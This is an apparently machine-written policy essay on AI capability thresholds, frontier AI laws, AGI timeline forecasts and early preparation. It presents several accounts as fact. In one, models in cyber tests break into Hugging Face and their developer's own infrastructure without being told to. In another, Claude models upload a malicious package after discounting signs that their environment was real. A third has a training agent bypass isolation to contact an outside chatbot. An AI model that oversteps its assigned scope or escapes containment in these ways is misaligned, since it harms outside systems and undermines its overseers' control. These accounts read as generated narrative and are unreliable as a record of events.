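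Some dangers appear only once a model is in use. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI disclosed that a model trained for very long tasks had failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused staff access to the model and built new tests based on the failures.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticised the High threshold for cyberattacks as vague. It also raised the concern that AI could greatly strengthen human hackers before it automated anything, and said it was very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would require of its safeguards. The Critical threshold sounded extremely high, but a model reached it less than 17 months after OpenAI published the framework.

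### When the tests themselves caused harm

According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the attack on Hugging Face began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack computers, with their safeguards reduced to show their full ability. The models broke into Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had told them to target, and into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

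OpenAI had good reason to reduce the safeguards, since testing a model that refuses to attack anything measures very little. But a thorough test of a dangerous ability requires a dangerous model, and the test is safe only if the surrounding barriers hold. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident, but it had deliberately reduced those safeguards for the test.

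The model mainly responsible for the harm was an internal research model about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. The first model OpenAI designated Critical was Astra, which was not involved. The framework applied its strictest development-stage rules only to Critical models, so serious harm came from a model below the threshold meant to prevent harm during development.

Other companies had similar failures. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence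 that their environment was real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to conceal their actions. CNN reported that a Meta model had also entered a company's systems during a test, and The Indian Express reported the same of Google's Gemini.

Failures at four leading developers within a few months suggest that companies were better at measuring whether models could attack computers than at containing the models that could. OpenAI had also focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

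OpenAI's monitoring has since improved, as a second lapse showed. On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed OpenAI's isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The monitoring noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now has a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, so the remaining delay is in deciding to give that order.

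OpenAI also trained Astra to respect limits and built a test that resembled the July incident, with tempting targets outside the assigned task. Sol went after them in about half of the trials, and Astra in none. In an update to Astra's system card, OpenAI cautioned that the absence of failures in these tests does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research and two other outside groups would assess its models and monitoring from inside the company.

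OpenAI has also come to accept that precautions must start earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whether or not the model has reached a threshold. This is a sensible response to an accident that happened below a threshold.

### Anthropic's retreat from a promise to pause

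A threshold fails most clearly when a company reaches it and then declines to do what it promised. Anthropic's original policy committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it no longer made sense to make commitments alone while competitors raced ahead. The argument is that if only the most careful company stops, less careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer study the most capable models or influence how others build them. Anthropic also found that it often couldn't tell from tests whether a model had reached a capability threshold. It thought that no single company could provide some of the protections its higher safety levels would need, such as security against theft by a hostile government.

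Anthropic replaced the old promise with a promise to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of its safety goals. It still committed to delaying development, but only if it was ahead of its competitors and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft, told *TIME* that he worried about danger rising gradually without any single moment that would set off an alarm. This is a strong objection. Without a fixed line that forces a decision, a company can publish ten reports, each describing slightly more risk than the last, and never reach a point at which it has to stop.

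Critics raised the decision again in November, when the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

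Anthropic's reasoning about competition may well be correct, but it already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The main change was that Anthropic now had more to lose by keeping the promise. A promise to pause is useful mainly because it holds when pausing would hurt the company, so dropping it at that point gives outsiders reason to doubt other voluntary promises, including OpenAI's charter promise to assist a rival.

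OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, but it sets conditions. OpenAI must announce the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its requirements, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

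### Triggers in law

Laws can bind every competitor at once, which addresses Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy. None of the main laws on frontier AI requires AGI to exist before it applies. The European Union's AI Act uses the similar-sounding term "general-purpose AI", but this refers to the range of tasks a model can do, not to human-level skill. Lawmakers use numerical thresholds to single out the most powerful models or the largest companies.

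| Law | What triggers the main duties | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training with more than 10^25 calculations, or designation by the European Commission | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect models from theft |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Training with more than 10^26 calculations, with most duties for companies that earn over $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
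| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A large frontier developer that earns over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from the start of 2027 | A large frontier developer | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York can impose fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' guide *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

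Computing power is a convenient trigger because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and a regulator can check the figure afterwards. But it doesn't measure how dangerous the resulting model is. As developers learn to train more efficiently, a model below the threshold can gain abilities that once required far more computing power. The revenue trigger could let a small company with a dangerous model escape the heaviest duties. Lawmakers have chosen triggers that are easy to check, while the companies' thresholds track danger more closely but are harder to check.

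California's law combines the two. Computing power and revenue determine which companies it covers, and each company has to define its own thresholds for catastrophic risk in its published framework. The state can penalise a company for breaking its framework, so a voluntary promise has some legal force. The company can still rewrite the framework, but it has to publish the new version and justify the change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both its framework under the California law and its public summary for the EU's code of practice.

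The test incidents also showed that a law may not cover a model nobody has released. Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report in December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped their test environments. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web. If they are right, a model being tested could break into a company in Europe without its developer breaching the EU rules written for the most powerful models. California's law comes closer to covering unreleased models, because it requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

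### Government review in the United States

The US government has intervened more directly than any of these laws provides for, and with less explanation. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

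*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, argues that the voluntary review amounts to licensing in practice. A company that has seen a rival lose its best products for nearly three weeks has good reason to treat the review as compulsory.

These interventions show that a government can act quickly on a specific model without settling whether it is AGI, but they don't show that the government acted for good reasons. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. If nobody outside the government knows which abilities it tests for or what result would lead it to intervene, the threshold is even vaguer than "AGI", whose competing definitions are at least public. Developers then can't prepare, and the public can't tell a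 safety decision from a political one.

### Amodei's proposed wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed putting precautions into law. Frontier labs would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause.

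The wait is aimed at the feedback loop in AI research. If it simply adds 60 to 90 days between generations of models, it would slow a lab most when AI was improving fastest, which is when testers would have the most to check. A lab that takes 180 days per generation would take 240 to 270, a third to a half longer. A lab that had got down to 30 days would take 90 to 120, three to four times as long.

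Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was seeking rules to protect itself from competitors. Anthropic can more easily afford evaluators and withstand a three-month delay than a newcomer can. But the objection applies less to the delay than to the paperwork, because only labs with models much stronger than previous ones would have to wait, and few newcomers will have such a model.

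Safety advocates had a different complaint, that a draft bill Anthropic had earlier circulated in Congress was weaker than the main bill already there. Politico published the draft in October. It would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported that the draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic agreed to rewrite. The plan in Amodei's November essay appears to go further, but it could lose its strongest parts before it becomes law.

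Someone also has to decide when a model is "much stronger". If the threshold were a ten-point gain on some index, a lab could improve its models nine points at a time and never wait. Measuring each new model against the last one that completed a wait would close this loophole, as long as the index measured the right abilities. An American law also would not bind developers in other countries. Their progress might reduce the benefit of the wait, although delaying the leading labs could still matter if those labs were well ahead.

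A delay accomplishes little unless people use the time. Ninety days would be enough to repeat Irregular's tests of Astra and investigate the results, but probably not to invent a way to detect a model that deliberately underperforms.

### Are thresholds any clearer than "AGI"?

Capability thresholds are still somewhat vague, but less so than the term "AGI." Someone who doubts that Astra is Critical can ask Irregular to test it on more fully hardened systems, and the result should move both sides in the same direction. In a dispute over whether Astra is AGI, the two sides mean different things by the word, so a doubter may accept every test result and still want a different kind of test.

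OpenAI's threshold would be clearer still if it replaced "many" with a number of systems, specified which defences a hardened system must have, and let an outside body choose the targets. Some vagueness would remain, since no list of targets can represent every computer an attacker might care about. But a company can act while it is still uncertain, as OpenAI did on 7 August, when "cannot rule out" was enough for it to tighten its controls. "We cannot rule out that this is AGI" has been a defensible statement about frontier models for years, but an engineer can't use it to decide which safeguard to build.

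Even when the conditions for taking precautions are clear, someone has to enforce them. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because the thresholds were unclear, but also because it judged that pausing on its own would give up too much and achieve too little. Clearer thresholds would not have changed that judgment. The most useful changes to the present system are therefore those that take the final decision away from the company selling the model, such as independent audits in Illinois or a legal power to block training. Waiting for AGI would leave that decision with the companies and add a dispute over what counts as AGI.

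## How can anyone prepare for the next stage without knowing its date?

Safeguards take time to build, so a government or company that waits until a model is dangerous may not have them ready. Ideally it would plan backward from the date the danger will arrive, but nobody knows that date, and forecasts made in 2026 for similar-sounding events differ by more than 20 years.

### What the forecasters are forecasting

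In November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much closer (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). So did Sentinel, a team that tries to anticipate and respond to large-scale catastrophes (Croxton, *‘I was seriously wrong’*, 2026). In 2025, François Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now expected AGI in about five years instead of ten. The longest forecasts in the table come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events.

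| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 (previously 2031) |
| Chollet | AI that learns new things as efficiently as people do | About 2030 |
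| Superforecasters | Most of the survey's panel agrees that AI outperforms strong professionals in every desk job | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI experts | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. A company could replace its researchers with AI while the AI was still worse at planning events than a good event planner. The survey's standard is also unusually strict. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Companies' best models would not count if they were kept for internal use.

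But the strict standard can't explain the whole difference. AI that was better than top experts at virtually everything would meet most of the survey's conditions, and the AI Futures Project thinks such AI could exist before 2028. The median expert in the survey gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, which implies roughly a 20% chance by 2039.

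The AI Futures Project changed its mind mainly because of a METR investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

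The forecasters tried several methods, most of which put the replacement of human researchers between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods use figures from or about the same company. The forecasts also moved a long way in three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed the group's dates, and even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be 1.7 times as fast by November. The forecasts could move again, in either direction.

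The longer forecasts have problems too. The Forecasting Research Institute finished its survey in May, before GPT-6 Astra and METR's investigation. It had also asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median answers from all three groups surveyed, including the public, were three to four hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public most consistently expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but someone who assumed that the leaders' six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have done well.

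A good record of predicting test scores doesn't settle when AGI will arrive, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who expects "high-level machine intelligence" to take several decades. Surveys usually define this as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Erdil thinks benchmarks are weaker evidence of how close that is, so he need not expect slower progress on them.

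Sentinel's members also disagree among themselves. In an earlier round, their individual median dates were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. The latest date is 19 years after the middle one, so planning for a range is safer than planning for a single year.

### How early must work begin?

Someone building a defence needs to know how long it will take to build and how fast the relevant ability is growing. Suppose the defence takes 12 months and the ability doubles every four months. The ability will double three times during the work, growing eightfold. Engineers therefore have to start by the time it reaches one eighth of the dangerous level, when the models may still seem harmless.

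In general, if the defence takes *L* months and the ability doubles every *D* months, work must start by the time the ability reaches 2^(−*L*/*D*) of the dangerous level.

| Time to build | Doubling time | Latest starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months | About three fifths of the dangerous level |
| 12 months | 6 months | One quarter |
| 12 months | 4 months | One eighth |
| 12 months | 3 months | One sixteenth |
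| 24 months | 4 months | One sixty-fourth |

A four-month doubling time is realistic for some abilities. In April, the AI Futures Project estimated that METR's time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. These horizons are mostly measured on software tasks, so they are a poor guide to how fast AI is improving at biology or persuasion.

If engineers start the 12-month project when the ability is at half the dangerous level, it will reach that level after four months, with eight months of work left. By the time they finish, the ability will be at four times the dangerous level, and a defence designed for the original danger may no longer work. Later updates can have the same problem. If each takes 12 months and engineers design it for the models they see at the start, the ability will have grown eightfold by the time the update is ready.

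They can escape this by designing for much stronger models than they have seen, or by finding ways to build faster. Governments can also delay the dangerous ability, though the 60-to-90-day wait that Dario Amodei proposes is shorter than one doubling in this example. Some defences don't need to keep pace. A hospital with offline backups can restore its records after an attack, however skilled the attacker was.

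The calculation also assumes steady progress. Suppose the first doubling takes four months, and each later one takes a quarter less time than the one before. The ability then reaches the dangerous level after a little over nine months. When the defence is ready at 12 months, the ability is at about three and a half times that level. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November, warns that automating AI research could cause such an acceleration, which could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards.

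AI abilities are already hard to measure. METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a gap of more than three and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, that is over 14 months of progress, longer than the whole project in the example. Kinniment and colleagues concluded in November that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. It can be just as hard to say what level of ability is dangerous. Lifland and colleagues admit that they don't know what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It is therefore reasonable to start earlier than the date the formula gives, as long as the defence isn't too expensive.

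### When is it worth preparing early?

Suppose a government can start building a defence now or in two years. Starting now costs an extra $1 billion because some of the early work will turn out to be useless. If the danger arrives when the early defence would be ready but the later one would not, waiting leads to $20 billion of damage that starting now would have prevented. If there is a 20% chance of that, waiting has an expected cost of $4 billion, so the government should start now.

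The two choices are equally good when the chance is 5%, since 5% of $20 billion is $1 billion. Several changes would reverse the conclusion:

- At a 3% chance, waiting has an expected cost of only $600 million.
- If the chance is 20% but the defence prevents only a fifth of the damage, starting early saves $800 million on average and still costs $1 billion.
- If the early rules also do $4 billion of harm, for example by keeping useful products off the market, starting early costs $5 billion to save $4 billion.

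This calculation explains why people with different forecasts can agree on some precautions but not others. Someone who puts the chance at 10% and someone who puts it at 60% should both buy the $1 billion defence. But if a long pause in AI development would cost $400 billion and prevent $1 trillion of damage, the break-even chance is 40%, so only the second person should support it. Lifland and colleagues want a pause, or at least a much slower pace, followed by an international agreement. Anyone who rejects their forecast can reasonably reject that proposal and still support cheaper preparations.

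Actual probabilities are hard to find. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. If the risk were the same every year, 62% would mean about 4% a year, or nearly 8% over the two years in the example. That is above the 5% break-even point, but the estimate covers every kind of AI disaster, and one defence would prevent only some of them.

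An average can also hide the difference between losses people can recover from and losses they can't. Some of AI's leading researchers warned in September that people are unprepared for a rapid "intelligence explosion" (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). If they are right that the window for action may close, a government that prepares too late may not get a second chance, whereas preparing too early would waste some money.

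Early preparation can do lasting harm too. A government in a hurry may base its rules on the methods today's largest companies use, so smaller competitors have to copy those methods or leave the market. Officials may spend years on a danger that never appears and overlook a different one. After a few false alarms, people may ignore later warnings. These are good reasons to put an expiry date on untested rules and to keep companies from writing the standards they have to meet.

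The objection is much weaker against measures that would be useful anyway. If the $1 billion defence also prevents $1 billion of ordinary cybercrime, it has paid for itself even if the feared ability never arrives, so its supporters don't need to predict the date.

Another way to limit waste is to spend money now on the ability to act later. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes "Freedom of Action", a strategy from the research organisation RAND. It recommends that the United States invest in keeping its options open, because nobody knows what path AI will take. The proposals include technology for checking whether countries are keeping an AI agreement, ways to see who is using large amounts of computing power, and emergency plans. Without the checking technology, governments might decide on a pause and be unable to enforce it. But RAND's aims include securing American advantage, so other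 countries may see parts of the plan as a threat.

### Finding the flaws first

Fixing software flaws comes about as close as any AI policy to being useful no matter when the next stage arrives. For example, security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, and found two critical flaws. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

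The researchers had done the most valuable preparation by looking for flaws before attackers found them, and PHP's developers produced fixes. But word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would strike before the repairs were in place. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

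That is a fairly good outcome, though it doesn't show that the fixes alone prevented a disaster. Attackers may have been slow, or may have succeeded without anyone noticing. A fix protects a website only after its owner installs it, and attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new code. AI had shortened the search for flaws, but thousands of organisations still had to update their servers. Automatic updates and a tested plan for taking a site offline would shorten that stage, and both would be useful even if AI stopped improving.

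### Replacing the locks

Weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, take far longer to repair. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. They wrote in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. They announced no pause, but had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

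Cryptographers have spent years preparing for a different danger without knowing when it will arrive. A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption in use today. The US standards agency NIST asked for replacement methods in 2016 and published its first three finished standards in 2024. Companies and governments then had to begin replacing the old methods in their own systems, which also takes years.

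The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a rule for this problem. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until somebody can break it. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some secrets will come out too early, because an attacker can store encrypted data now and read it later. If medical records must stay private for ten years and replacing the encryption takes five, twelve years' warning is not enough, because records encrypted just before the change would be exposed for the last three of their ten years.

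The work to protect encryption from quantum computers only partly helps against AI, since AI might find weaknesses in the new methods too. A more general preparation is to write software so that engineers can swap encryption methods without rebuilding the whole system. This helps whether the attack comes from a quantum computer, an AI model or a human researcher.

The companies and the agency seem to have been less prepared to decide who should know about such discoveries. Secrecy gives defenders time, but it also keeps outside experts from helping. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure and against slowing research, since nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few labs. Her argument is strong where a replacement exists, but when there isn't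 one, a short delay in publishing could prevent a good deal of harm if people use the time to build it.

### A slow change in call centres

Workers may need to prepare even when nothing sudden happens. Global call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 report by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, but the timing doesn't prove that chatbots caused all of it.

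The Philippines, where call centres are a major employer, prepared mainly for growth. In 2022 its industry association set a target of 2.5 million jobs by 2028 across call centres and related office services. The industry has not collapsed so far, and the association says its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, 2026). Paying every call centre worker to retrain in 2023 would have wasted much of the money.

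But in the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Retraining schemes that assume people will have no work would miss this loss of pay. Wage insurance addresses it better, by paying displaced workers part of the difference when they take a lower-paid job. The United States has offered a version to older workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. It costs little if few people lose their jobs and expands automatically if many do, so nobody has to predict the year. It would not be enough if AI left people with no jobs to move to.

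### Preparing institutions or building resilience

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the broadest case for early preparation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI able to speed up research could produce a century's worth of technological progress within a few years. They ask readers to imagine the last hundred years of discoveries happening in ten, while human institutions worked at their usual speed. The 13-day Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted about 31 hours.

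MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that making AI do what its developers intend would solve only part of the problem. Governments would also face, in quick succession, new weapons, new ways for a small group to seize power, competition for resources in space, and the question of what people owe to digital minds. They argue that governments can't leave all of these problems to superintelligent AI, because some will arrive before AI can help and some opportunities will close early. For example, countries may agree to share power while nobody knows who will be ahead, but whichever country pulls ahead will have much less reason to sign.

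That last argument is persuasive about when to make an agreement, but less so about whether people will keep it. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safety measures fell behind, then dropped the promise once keeping it looked likely to hurt the company. An early agreement needs enforcement that still works after one side pulls ahead.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make nearly the opposite forecast, that institutions will have decades to adapt. They distrust policies that depend on predicting particular disasters and prefer resilience, which means improving society's ability to cope with whatever happens, foreseen or not. Their proposals include research on AI's risks, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger defences where attackers would strike.

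They oppose keeping powerful models in the hands of a few companies. They argue that such restrictions are hard to enforce and make many products depend on the same few models, so one failure can spread widely. Restrictions also leave fewer outsiders able to study the models or build defences with them. This is a serious objection to general restrictions, but it is less convincing for abilities that help attackers much more than defenders, such as making a new pathogen, because a vaccine takes longer to produce and distribute than an outbreak takes to start.

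The two pairs disagree about the speed of change but agree on much about how to prepare. Neither wants governments to wait for certainty or for somebody to declare AGI. Both worry about power becoming too concentrated and want to use AI to improve society's defences and decisions. A government could require incident reports, train officials to understand the technology and rehearse its response to a major cyberattack without deciding which pair is right.

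Narayanan and Kapoor differ most from MacAskill and Moorhouse over irreversible harms. Resilience depends on surviving the first failure and learning from it, as website owners could after the PHP flaws. If a small group used AI to take permanent control of a country, there might be no opportunity to learn. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want people to work out the rules for such cases in advance, even though some of those cases will never arise. Such planning requires little sacrifice compared with a pause, so even someone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast has reason to support some of it.
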